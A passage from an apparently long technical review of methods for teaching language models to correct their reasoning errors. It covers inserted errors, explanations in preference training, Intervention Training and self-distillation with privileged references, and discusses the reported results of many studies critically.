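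The fine-tuned Qwen model's explanations helped a different model, DeepSeek, repair proofs. DeepSeek repaired 29% of the proofs with these explanations, but only 4% with the original Qwen model's. Neither DeepSeek nor Qwen repaired as many alone. However, the fine-tuned Qwen model had also learned to suggest fixes, often by naming the theorem to replace and its replacement. If DeepSeek received these suggestions too, it may have succeeded mainly by following them.

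### Errors followed at once by corrections

Some training text contains an error and its correction with almost nothing in between. If a model can learn to correct itself from such text, it doesn't need an explanation to do so.

The best-known positive result is from Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on artificial school maths problems, in which each step of a solution calculates one quantity from others. The usual mistake is to start on a quantity before calculating the ones it depends on. The researchers inserted such false starts into correct solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step.

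Training with errors raised accuracy from 78% to 94% on problems that needed 23 operations, when the training problems had needed at most 15. The total amount of training text was the same, so the models trained with errors had seen fewer problems. The best results came from inserting errors at the highest rate tested, a 50% chance of a false start before each step.

The models didn't learn to make the errors. When the error rate was 20%, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Ye and colleagues found that excluding the wrong steps from the loss, which researchers often do as a precaution, was generally unnecessary.

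They also tested detecting errors separately from correcting them. A small add-on could tell with 99% accuracy, from the internal states of a model trained only on correct solutions, whether a quantity was ready to calculate. But when they used this to make the model go back and try again at random, accuracy rose only from 78% to about 80%, a much smaller gain than from training the model to write corrections.

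This worked well only at the scale of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. When Ye and colleagues trained a model on correct solutions and then trained an adapter on the errors and corrections, accuracy barely improved, and it fell with the smallest adapters. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, but it required about as much text as the original training.

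None of these experiments included explanations. They would have added little anyway, because every inserted error is of the same kind and would get the same explanation, that the model hasn't yet calculated something it needs.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried a similar method on existing models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They inserted one to four errors into a fifth of the training solutions and followed each error with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They left the wrong steps out of the loss.

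Accuracy on multiplication was less than 5 points higher than with training on correct solutions alone. On Sudoku, it was about 10 points higher for two of the models and no higher for the third.

The models had learned to correct the inserted errors but often failed to notice real ones. The researchers gave each model a partial solution that ended in an error, and checked whether its next step admitted the mistake:

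| Model and task | Noticed inserted errors | Noticed errors by a model trained only on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last row, Qwen corrected only 40% of the real errors, compared with 99% of the inserted ones. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the wrong step.

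Unrealistic inserted errors are an unlikely explanation for the multiplication results. For 100 solutions with real errors from each model, the researchers generated 10,000 inserted errors at the same point, and at least 95% of the real errors appeared among them token for token. They didn't report this check for Sudoku, so Gemma's drop from 83% to 20% on multiplication is better evidence than Qwen's larger drop.

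Wu and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is in the context of the errors. Their program inserted errors at random places, where the model would usually have got the step right. The model therefore assigns the wrong number a low probability, and it can learn to react to that signal. When the model makes an error itself, the wrong step is the one it assigns the highest probability, so the signal is missing. This also fits with Qwen repeating its wrong steps, and it is a reason to collect a model's own errors, whether or not anyone explains them.

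*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) is a similar case with a larger model. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that start off topic, admit the error and then answer properly. They then pushed the model off topic by altering its internal activations. The more of these examples they used, the more often the model tried to correct itself, but its new attempts were no more likely to be improvements.

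Pan and colleagues had more success with invented errors. They avoided sampling at high temperatures because it produced nonsense that the student model wouldn't normally write. But GPT-4o also wrote the corrected solutions, so the student may have learned from those. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, used the same correct steps with and without inserted errors.

None of this rules out a role for explanations. "Ah! I made a mistake" is the same every time and gives no hint about what to do differently. Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning of this kind must either match the model's own errors or add much richer information that leads the model to try another strategy. An explanation such as "you forgot to carry the 1" might provide that information, but they didn't test one.

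### When the difference between the answers is hard to see

Explanations should help most when a reader can't easily tell which difference between two answers matters. The answers to the Natalia problem have only one relevant difference. But two essays can differ in length, tone, accuracy and structure, and labeling one as better doesn't identify which of these differences made it better.

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, studied pairs like these. Their method extends direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. They had a language model write the reason for each preference, and added a term to the loss that rewards the model for predicting this text:

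$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} - \gamma \log \pi(e \mid x, \text{preferred answer}, \text{rejected answer})$$

γ sets how much the explanations count. With explanations, the model needed as little as a third of the data to do as well as it did without them. With the same amount of data, its win rate against the model before preference training was 8–9% higher. The model trained on explanations also had more text to learn from, which may account for some of the improvement. Unlike in the Lean experiment, the model doesn't have to write an explanation before answering.

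Just and colleagues also use information theory to describe when explanations help. Let *S* be a question with its two answers, *Z* the fact of which answer is better, and *E* the explanation. The information that *E* adds about *Z* can't exceed the uncertainty that remains after reading *S*:

$$I(Z; E \mid S) \le H(Z \mid S) \le 1 \text{ bit}$$

If the two answers are essays of similar quality, the uncertainty about which is right may be close to one bit, as for a coin toss. For a maths problem it is zero in principle, because a good enough reader can work out which answer is right. An explanation of a maths error can therefore only save the reader work. This may still help a small model a lot with a hard problem.

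The exceptions that Alazraki and colleagues found fit this idea only loosely. Explanations improved results in 6 of the 28 combinations on PRM800K, the dataset with competition problems, compared with 3 of the 63 on the other datasets. But most of these nine gains were 2 points or less, and none were on AQuA, which is also hard.

The best evidence for explanations in prompts is still the study by Avsian and colleagues, in which advice based on people's checked explanations did much better than advice based on correct solutions. The version with correct solutions apparently kept the question and wrong answer, so this is close to the comparison we want. But people had revised the explanations until they worked, so the explanations could include information that isn't in either answer. The choice of errors mattered just as much. When the researchers chose errors at random instead of picking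 a typical one from each group, the average gain fell from 8.95 points to 0.13.

On GSM8K, where the right answers are clear, even the checked explanations helped less than adding to each prompt the most similar question the model had already solved. Adding that question raised scores by 3.2 points on average, without using any wrong answers or explanations.

The level of detail may matter as well. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a method that sorts a model's failures into categories and writes guidance for each, with examples of correct and incorrect work. Replacing the detailed guidance with a short version lowered performance by about two percentage points, more than any other change tested, including skipping the categories and writing the guidance directly from ten failed attempts.

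Another option is to make the difference between the answers easier to see. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), a stronger model rewrites each wrong answer to be shorter while keeping the wrong result, because using the original wrong answers, reflections and corrections directly worked less well. For long reasoning full of abandoned attempts, this rewriting might partly replace an explanation if it keeps the step that caused the wrong result.

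## Is a corrected step better training data than a written account?

If explanations often add little beyond the wrong and right answers, researchers could leave them out and train on the correction alone. Yang and colleagues do this in Intervention Training (InT). The model compares its failed attempt with a reference solution and writes a long account of what went wrong, but the training text contains only one replacement step from that account.

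### How Intervention Training works

For each training problem *x* with reference *r*, the procedure is:

1. The model writes an attempt *w*, which a program splits at line breaks into steps *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on.
2. If the final answer is wrong, the model receives *x*, *r* and *w* in the olympiad-teacher prompt described earlier. It returns the number *k* of the first wrong step and a replacement step *v*.
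3. The researchers discard *v* if it contains the final answer. Otherwise the model continues from the steps before the error plus *v*, 32 separate times, and they keep *v* only if at least one continuation is right.
4. They fine-tune the model on the steps before the error, followed by *v*.
5. They train the resulting model by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a score of 1 or 0 for the final answer.

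Step 4 maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(v \mid x, w_{<k}) + \sum_{t=1}^{k-1} \log \pi(w_t \mid x, w_{<t})\right]$$

Here π is the model, *w*₍<*t*₎ means all the steps before step *t*, and 𝔼 is the average over the failed attempts. The first term makes the replacement more likely at the point where the model went wrong. Since probabilities add up to one, this takes probability away from other continuations, usually including the original error. The sum makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led there. (In the paper's version the sum runs to *k*, which would include the wrong step, but the algorithm and the text both stop before it.)

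For the Natalia problem, the training text might be "Natalia sold 48 clips in April. In May she sold 48/2 = 24." It would leave out the wrong step, the final answer, and any explanation of why the model should halve 48.

Fine-tuning prepares the model for reinforcement learning, where the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success. At 5%, about a third do. So even a small improvement on a hard problem gives the model much more to learn from during reinforcement learning.

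Yang and colleagues started with about 4,500 hard problems and had 1,076 usable corrections after filtering. An earlier version of the method, described in *Patching Gaps In LLM Reasoning With Interventional Training*, relied on an oracle, such as a person or a stronger model, for the corrections.

### A poor explanation with a useful correction

Yang and colleagues print one output that shows why discarding the account may help. The problem asks how few distinct blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms can appear in an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating pattern. The model assumed that a sequence with finitely many such blocks must eventually repeat, and answered that the number is infinite.

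When shown the reference, the model correctly identified this assumption as the first error, but its explanation contradicted itself. It wrote that the assumption is true only for sequences with finitely many values, then gave a counterexample that uses only 0 and 1. Training on this account would have taught the model a false statement along with a true one.

The replacement step is better. It suggests considering the counterexample, the Fibonacci word, and adds that this sequence has exactly *k* + 1 distinct blocks of length *k*. Setting *k* = 2,025 gives the answer, 2,026. The step doesn't contain that number, so a search for the final answer wouldn't flag the step. This is the kind of leakage described in the earlier section on filters, and the model probably took the formula from the reference.

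### Does the replacement step rescue a failed attempt?

The first section gave some results from 334 problems that the untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had never solved. The full comparison also includes restarting just before the error, with no replacement step:

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Share of continuations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 40 of 334 | 0.0984% |
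| The steps before the error | 31 of 334 | 0.0726% |
| Those steps and the original error | 29 of 334 | 0.0713% |
| Those steps and a replacement written without the reference | 47 of 334 | 0.171% |
| Those steps and a replacement written with the reference | 80 of 334 | 1.56% |

By these figures, the replacement step made success 22 times as likely as the original error did, but the two columns are inconsistent. Solving 29 problems takes at least 29 correct continuations. With 32 continuations for each of 334 problems, that is 29 out of 10,688, or 0.27%, not 0.07%. The first four percentages must come from a larger number of continuations or a different calculation. The replacement still helps a lot, but if the problem counts and the 1.56% are right, the true ratio is at most about 6.

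Locating the error didn't help by itself, since the model did no better when it continued from the steps before the error than when it started from the question alone. Perhaps it often picked a step after the real error, which would leave that error in the steps it kept. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models succeeded 2–4 times as often when they restarted from before the first error as when the steps they kept still contained an error.

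A stronger locator also did better in an earlier test by Yang and colleagues. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro located the errors of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 235 problems. When the smaller model restarted from before the error, its share of correct continuations rose from 0.97% to 2.37%. Adding Gemini's replacement step raised it to 3.72%, so finding the error accounted for about half of the gain here.

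Another way to use a reference is to put its beginning in the prompt as a hint. The model was tested on 176 problems that it had failed in 16 attempts even with a hint. Given the steps before the error, it solved 11 with the hint, 18 with the replacement step instead, and 25 with both. A hint from the start of a solution gives little help with an error a hundred steps later.

### How much of the solution to train on

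Yang and colleagues next compared versions of the training text on 235 problems:

| Training text | Problems solved at least once | Share of attempts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the error and the replacement, filtered | 202 of 235 | 7.71% |
| The same, without the filter | 196 of 235 | 5.06% |
| Replacement only | 162 of 235 | 2.87% |
| Steps before the error, replacement and the rest of a correct solution | 111 of 235 | 2.31% |

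They don't state which model wrote these corrections. The number and source of the problems match the earlier test with Gemini, so the model may not have been correcting its own mistakes.

Without the earlier steps, a fine-tuned model may start its solution differently and make a different error, so the replacement never becomes relevant. The filter raised the success rate by half, but that was only six more solved problems.

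The harm from including the rest of the solution is more surprising, because that text is correct. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying whole solutions narrows the range of approaches the model explores in later reinforcement learning. But they seem to have measured these results straight after fine-tuning, so something must have caused the harm before reinforcement learning began. Length may be part of the cause. A replacement step is typically under 200 tokens and a full rollout averages nearly 7,000, so the correction can be a tiny part of what the model learns to reproduce from a complete solution.

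An older method found the opposite. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Explore*, located errors without any written account. The model continued four times from each step of a wrong solution, and the first step from which every continuation failed counted as the first error. The researchers then trained the model to prefer a correct continuation to that one wrong step. These are the results for DeepSeek-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model:

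| Preferred text | Rejected text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole correct solution | A whole wrong solution | 74.83% | 34.92% |
| Correct continuation to the end | First wrong step | 78.47% | 37.68% |
| First correct step only | First wrong step | 75.74% | 35.76% |
| Correct continuation to the end | First wrong step and everything after it | 75.89% | 36.82% |

Focusing on the first error helped, but the model learned more from the whole correct continuation than from one correct step. The studies differ in ways that could explain this. Hwang and colleagues used easier problems with much shorter solutions, and their training contrasts correct text with incorrect text, while InT trains the model to imitate correct text.

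Their way of finding the error wouldn't work on InT's problems. If a model has failed a problem 128 times, four continuations from the first step will almost certainly fail too, and the method would mark that step as the error whether or not it was wrong. The result also depends on the number of continuations. On MATH, the average position of the supposed first error moved from step 1.86 with four continuations to 3.13 with 32, although training on the later positions didn't improve scores. A reference lets the model check whether a step is true, as well as whether it can reach the right answer from there.

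*CausalOPD* (2026), a method for reasoning about chains of causes, reverses both of InT's choices. It trains the model on the repaired step and its continuation, and uses the steps before the error only as context. Researchers haven't settled how much of the text around a correction to train on.

### Results after reinforcement learning

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct in different ways and then ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning on each version. One comparison used the reference solutions as training text. Another used "self-reflections", which were whole solutions the model rewrote after seeing the reference and its failed attempt. A third skipped fine-tuning and put hints in the prompts during reinforcement learning.

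The tests were four sets of hard competition problems: IMO-AnswerBench, the November 2025 Harvard-MIT competition, AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist. The last column below averages only these four, because the published average also includes the score on the training problems.

| Training | Published average | Training problems | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.17 | 5.53 | 11.68 | 25.08 |
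| Reinforcement learning (RL) only | 28.26 | 13.47 | 23.46 | 31.96 |
| RL with hints | 28.56 | 23.06 | 16.89 | 29.93 |
| Reference solutions, then RL | 20.76 | 19.07 | 11.56 | 21.18 |
| Self-reflections, then RL | 27.60 | 23.19 | 15.53 | 28.71 |
| InT, then RL | 33.72 | 28.83 | 25.62 | 34.94 |

InT has the highest average with or without the training problems, but excluding them reduces its lead over plain reinforcement learning from 5.5 points to 3.0. Compared with plain reinforcement learning, hints and self-reflections raised scores on the training problems by about 10 points but lowered the average on new problems. Self-reflections scored slightly higher than InT on AMO-Bench, 36.72 against 36.16.

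The abstract reports a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, but plain reinforcement learning accounts for almost 12 of them. The remaining 2.2 points amount to less than one problem, because the researchers used only 40 problems, selected for answers that are easy to check. They sampled 128 answers to each, so luck in sampling isn't the main concern, but the methods could easily rank differently on another 40 problems.

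The training data included the other 360 IMO-AnswerBench problems. The methods in the table drew on the same pool, so comparing them with each other is fair, but this overlap makes the comparison with OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-20b less impressive. That model scored 23.36, and Qwen had already reached 23.46 after plain reinforcement learning.

In a similar experiment that Yang and colleagues report, Gemini wrote the corrections for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. After InT on 64 problems, the model scored about 2 points higher on average across seven tests than after reinforcement learning on 1,216 problems, though most of that lead came from one test. A model correcting a weaker model's work is also doing a different task from correcting its own, so the evidence for self-written corrections comes from a single 4-billion-parameter model.

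### Is on-policy text the reason?

Yang and colleagues explain their results by how likely each kind of training text is under the original model. InT's text was the most likely, followed by self-reflections, solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and the reference solutions. After fine-tuning alone, the models' scores followed roughly the same order.

They argue that fine-tuning on unlikely text moves probability away from tokens the model prefers. This makes its predictions more uncertain, and its rollouts in reinforcement learning become too random to be useful. Longer fine-tuning can remove the uncertainty, but by then the model has memorised the new text and lost some of its own ways of reasoning. They add that the correlation is "not necessarily causal", and their project page describes on-policy text only as correlated with better performance.

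There is a good reason for that caution. They measured likelihood as an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of the tokens in an InT example come from the model's own failed attempt. Suppose 3,000 tokens before the error have an average negative log-likelihood of 0.3 (lower means more likely), and 150 replacement tokens have an average of 2. The average for the whole example is

$$\frac{3000 \times 0.3 + 150 \times 2}{3150} \approx 0.38$$

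The example looks very on-policy even though the correction itself is quite unlikely. InT may still work because training on most of the example's text hardly changes the model. But the measurement doesn't show that a model easily learns its own corrections.

InT and self-reflection also differ in ways other than likelihood. InT's examples stop at the correction, while self-reflections continue to the final answer, and the design study suggests that continuing to the answer can do harm by itself. InT kept only examples from which the model could succeed, and the description of the self-reflections includes no such filter.

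Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, offer a useful comparison because they used the same base model and one of the same sources of problems. They gave the model part of a reference as a hint and had it write a solution from the beginning. Fine-tuning on these solutions and correct ones written without a hint, before reinforcement learning, gave better results than reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning on the human solutions did much worse.

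This supports the argument for on-policy text, and two groups have now found that raw references give poor results. But it weakens the case for a single corrected step, because the model learned from complete solutions and the method of Wu and colleagues never shows the model its wrong answer. Comparing these solutions with InT's examples on the same tests would be useful.

Hwang and colleagues compared corrections written by different models. After similar training, DeepSeek-Math on its own solved 71.42% of GSM8K problems, and Mistral-7B solved 63.68%. Yet Mistral reached 68.46% when it learned from its own correct continuations and only 66.79% when it learned from DeepSeek's. With GPT-4's continuations, it reached 69.14%. Text closer to the model's own seems to help, but text from a good enough model can apparently work just as well. GPT-4 also followed a different procedure, in which it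 identified the error directly and imitated the style of the earlier steps.

The most direct test varies the amount of inserted text. *MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) adds corrections during reinforcement learning instead of before it. A judge model reviews each rollout in chunks, cuts it off before the first wrong step, inserts a correction of up to 64 tokens and lets the model continue. The final answer determines the score, so a bad correction that leads to a wrong answer doesn't earn a reward. In one printed example, the judge replaced a correct step with one that had the wrong sign, and the model followed it to a wrong answer.

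Scores were highest when inserted tokens made up about 2–4% of the text. With much more than that, models did worse than with no corrections. The researchers varied the amount deliberately, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation, although more insertions also mean more chances for the judge to make a mistake.

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to insert few tokens. If the model assigns each inserted token a probability of at least ν, then inserting *N* tokens can expose solutions up to (1/ν)^*N* times less likely than those the model could normally find. They argue that beyond some point, such solutions are too unlikely to learn from. The argument doesn't establish where that point is in practice. With ν = 0.5, a single insertion of 64 tokens allows a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁹.

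One experiment used the same 4-billion-parameter model as InT, and the judge was a copy of the original model with a private solution plan in its prompt. The average score on three competition tests rose from 47.26 with plain reinforcement learning to 52.29 or 48.47, depending on how training treated the inserted tokens. Replacing the usual judge with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, helped in some experiments and hurt in others.

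Other recent methods are designed to keep training text on-policy. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), which trains agents, corrects a rollout only when the whole group has failed, and each correction must be likely enough under the model. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) inserts no outside text. The model identifies its first wrong step without a reference, and training samples new continuations from there.

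### Corrections that include a diagnosis

These experiments don't compare a corrected step with a written account. Yang and colleagues' self-reflections are the closest to a written account in name, but the model was prompted to write a complete solution, not to explain the error. Where self-reflections do worse than InT, that is evidence against rewriting the whole solution. A model trained on a written account such as "the May step should halve 48, not double it" might have done better or worse than either.

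*Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does include a diagnosis. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each problem eight times. If at least two answers are right and at least four are wrong, it compares wrong answers with right ones from the same group. For each wrong answer, it writes a new solution that repeats the reasoning up to and including the error, says what is wrong, and continues correctly to the end. InT leaves out the error, the diagnosis and the continuation.

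The results for Qwen3-8B were mixed. Some versions first went through a preparatory stage of 45,000 examples, which included practice at writing such corrections:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 54.58% | 42.08% | 25.00% |
| RL with diagnosed corrections | 63.12% | 41.25% | 22.71% |
| Preparation, then RL only | 52.92% | 46.88% | 28.75% |
| Preparation, then RL with diagnosed corrections | 62.50% | 46.88% | 31.46% |

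Both large gains are on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, so each amounts to about three problems. Without preparation, the corrections slightly lowered the other two scores. Huang and colleagues also report that discarding the wrong reasoning and rewriting the solution from scratch worked less well, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' result for self-reflections.

Even here, the diagnosis itself may contribute little to training. The method multiplies the effect of each token in these solutions by a weight

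$$\text{weight} = \exp(\log p + H)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives that token and *H* measures how uncertain the model was at that point. If *p* = 0.01 and *H* = 1, the weight is about 0.03, so the token has almost no effect. Huang and colleagues designed this to protect the model from unlikely text, and they expect it to reduce the influence of the phrases that introduce a correction while preserving the mathematics.

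A fair comparison would use the same failed attempts and replacement steps, and vary only whether a reason comes before each replacement. The format in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) would suit this well because a solution can include an error-detection step followed by a corrected step. The error-detection step can either just signal that something is wrong or also explain why.

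## Can a copy of the model that has seen the reference act as teacher?

Unlike the training methods so far, on-policy self-distillation doesn't need a person or a model to write an explanation, a corrected step or a whole solution to train on. Instead, a copy of the model is given the reference and computes next-token probabilities at each point in the model's own answer. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. Researchers call the copy the teacher and the model in training the student, although at first they differ only in their prompts. The reference is often called "privileged information" because only the teacher sees it.

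### How the training works

The version for maths problems comes from Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. They assume, as STaR did, that making sense of a given solution is easier than finding one. For each question *x* with reference *r*:

1. The student writes an answer *y* of *T* tokens without seeing *r*.
2. The teacher receives *x*, *r* and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, followed by the student's answer. It writes nothing. The software only records its next-token probabilities at each position of *y*.
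3. The software compares these with the student's probabilities at the same positions.
4. An update to the student's weights brings the two closer together. The teacher doesn't change.

The loss is the average difference over all positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, r, y_{<t}) \;\Big\|\; \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here π₀ is the teacher, π is the student and *y*₍<*t*₎ is the student's answer before position *t*. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

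$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

We compute the divergence by dividing the teacher's probability for each possible next token *v* by the student's, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results using the teacher's probabilities as weights. The divergence is zero when teacher and student agree exactly, and large when the student gives a low probability to a token that the teacher favours.

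Suppose the student has written "In May she sold 48" for the Natalia problem, and only two tokens can come next, "×" and "/". The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The teacher has seen 48/2 in the reference and gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is

$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} \approx -0.208 + 1.354 = 1.146$$

If the answer has ten tokens and the student and teacher agree at the other nine positions, the loss is about 0.115. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the method, shows that the direction of the update depends on the student's probability minus the teacher's. This difference is +0.7 for "×" and −0.7 for "/", so training makes "×" less likely and "/" more likely. An update that moved the student's probabilities to 0.6 for "×" and 0.4 for "/" would cut the divergence at this position to 0.55.

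The teacher always has to continue from what the student wrote. Once the student has written "48 × 2 =", the natural next token is 96, with or without the reference. Unless the teacher predicts that the student will stop and go back, all its guidance about this mistake is in the one token where the student made it.

Zhao and colleagues also found that stylistic words often produced much larger divergences than mathematical tokens, so they cap each token's term in the sum. Later studies often set the cap at 0.05. Applied literally, the cap can also remove useful corrections. The term for "/" above is 1.354, so a cap of 0.05 would replace it with a constant, which has no effect on the weights. Only a slight push towards "×" would remain in this two-token example.

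Zhao and colleagues got better scores with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than ordinary reinforcement learning did, using one rollout of at most 1,024 tokens per problem. Reinforcement learning used eight rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens each, and within 100 steps more than half of its batches had no variation in score to learn from. However, the scores are for the best checkpoint, and Robert and Qader point out that the student reached 43.9% on AIME 2025 but finished training at 41.1%. They add that two runs of the same model can differ by as much as 15 points on a test of only 30 questions.

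### Giving the teacher a critique

An error explanation and a self-distillation teacher both turn a reference into guidance on the model's own attempt, the first in words and the second in probabilities. Researchers can combine the two by putting an explanation *e* in the teacher's prompt in place of the reference *r*. The student never sees *e* and doesn't learn to write it, but it learns to answer more like a model with *e* in its prompt.

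Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared the two kinds of prompt. The student was again Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 282 hard maths problems. A separate model, QwQ-32B, wrote the critiques after seeing the reference and the student's answer. It is about 19 times the student's size, so the student wasn't explaining its own errors. They tested each version with 12 attempts at each of 30 new problems:

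| Training | Average accuracy | Most common answer right | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Teacher sees the full solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Teacher sees a critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

The critique's average accuracy was 5.27 points higher than the full solution's and 16.11 points higher than reinforcement learning's. With 30 problems, 5.27 points is equivalent to fewer than two problems. Kara and Ersoy also used the test problems to pick the best of seven checkpoints separately for each figure, so the lead over the full solution could be luck.

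In these critiques, QwQ copies the student's correct steps, names the error in a phrase, replaces the wrong step and finishes the solution in the student's style. The teacher therefore still sees a complete correct solution, but one that follows the student's answer up to the error.

In the examples that Kara and Ersoy print, when the teacher saw the ordinary reference, it made almost every token of a fully correct answer less likely, because the reference took a different approach and used different wording. When it saw the critique instead, it made correct steps more likely and penalised the tokens after an error.

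Small changes to the critique's wording spoiled this. When QwQ wrote only that a step was correct, without copying it, the teacher penalised correct steps again. When QwQ quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the teacher made the wrong step more likely. Kara and Ersoy suspect that the teacher was copying, since language models tend to continue a phrase the way it continued earlier in the prompt. If so, a critique such as "48 × 2 is wrong, it should be 48/2" can make this kind of teacher assign a higher probability to "48 × 2", even though it would serve a person well.

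### When the model writes its own critique

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to self-explanation in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. They first checked whether a teacher with the reference reacts to errors at all. They had other models locate the errors in wrong answers to logic puzzles and maths problems, then measured how much the reference changed the teacher's probabilities just after the first error, compared with error-free places in the same answer.

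There was hardly any difference. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that to find an error, a model has to search two texts for where they conflict, and that it does this when writing a critique but not when producing next-token probabilities. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote critiques of its own answers using the same reference, it quoted a passage within five sentences of a real error in 18–21% of cases. The figure for OpenAI's gpt-5.2 was 57–67%. Each critique could list up to five errors, so some of these matches must be luck.

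Some of the small model's critiques were very poor. For one puzzle it listed five "errors", commented on each that "This is correct", and then copied out the reference answer. Even so, its critiques had some effect on the teacher:

| In the teacher's prompt | Extra reaction at the first error, logic puzzles | Easier maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −0.17 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B's critique of its own answer | +0.16 | +0.25 | +0.18 |
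| gpt-5.2's critique | +0.75 | +0.99 | +0.78 |

Values such as +0.75 are in standard deviations within an answer. The researchers split gpt-5.2's critiques into a quotation and a reason. The quotation mainly determined where the teacher's predictions changed, and the reason mainly determined whether the teacher gave the student's wrong continuation a lower probability. On the logic puzzles, the teacher often gave more probability to words such as "wait" and "but", which the reference alone didn't make more common after errors.

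They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on 320 puzzles and tested it on larger ones. It scored 50.9% after reinforcement learning and 56.7% when a teacher with the reference also guided the training. Adding critiques raised this to 59.3% when the student wrote them and 60.6% when gpt-5-mini did. The student's critiques took only 6% of the training time. This is some evidence that a model's explanations of its own errors help beyond the reference alone, but the 2.6-point gain is about 8 of the 300 test puzzles.

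### How much does the reference add?

A student can improve under this method without learning anything from the reference. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write long reasoning before answering, and in most of the successful experiments the teacher uses this mode and the student does not. The teacher then has two advantages, the reference and thinking mode. To separate their effects, researchers remove the reference and leave the teacher in thinking mode.

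Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, did this with Qwen3-8B. They also ran a teacher without thinking mode, and gave it either the right reference or the solution to a different problem. These are the students' average scores on four maths tests:

| Teacher | Reference | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 35.6% |
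| Thinking | Correct | 59.4% |
| Thinking | None | 60.3% |
| Not thinking | Correct | 59.5% |
| Not thinking | Solution to another problem | 67.6% |

The thinking teacher did as well without the reference, and the other teacher did better with an irrelevant reference. Perhaps any worked solution in the prompt makes the teacher favour careful reasoning, while the correct solution also lets it reach the answer with less reasoning. Shrestha and Tessier cite *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) for a similar result with mismatched solutions. In their own experiments, the value of the correct reference varied with model size and the training data.

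Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the same pattern in three sizes of Qwen3. After 100 updates, students whose teacher had seen only the problem scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points higher than students whose teacher had also seen the reference. Only the 1.4-point difference could easily be chance. They conclude that the student mostly learns reasoning that the model could already do in thinking mode.

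The reference sometimes helps. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, wrote six versions of the reference for each problem, from the bare answer to a full record of the reasoning. Training without any reference raised Qwen3-1.7B's score by 1.8 points, and training with a polished solution raised it by 3.1. The difference between the two was no longer statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons. Giving the teacher the answer to a different problem still raised the score by 1.7 points. With SmolLM3-3B, the full reasoning added 2 points halfway through training, but by the end the model scored lower than it had before training, whichever version was used.

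*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) studied self-distillation in code, science and tool use as well as maths. The gains didn't consistently carry over to new problems, and most came from overfitting or the transfer of existing reasoning behaviour.

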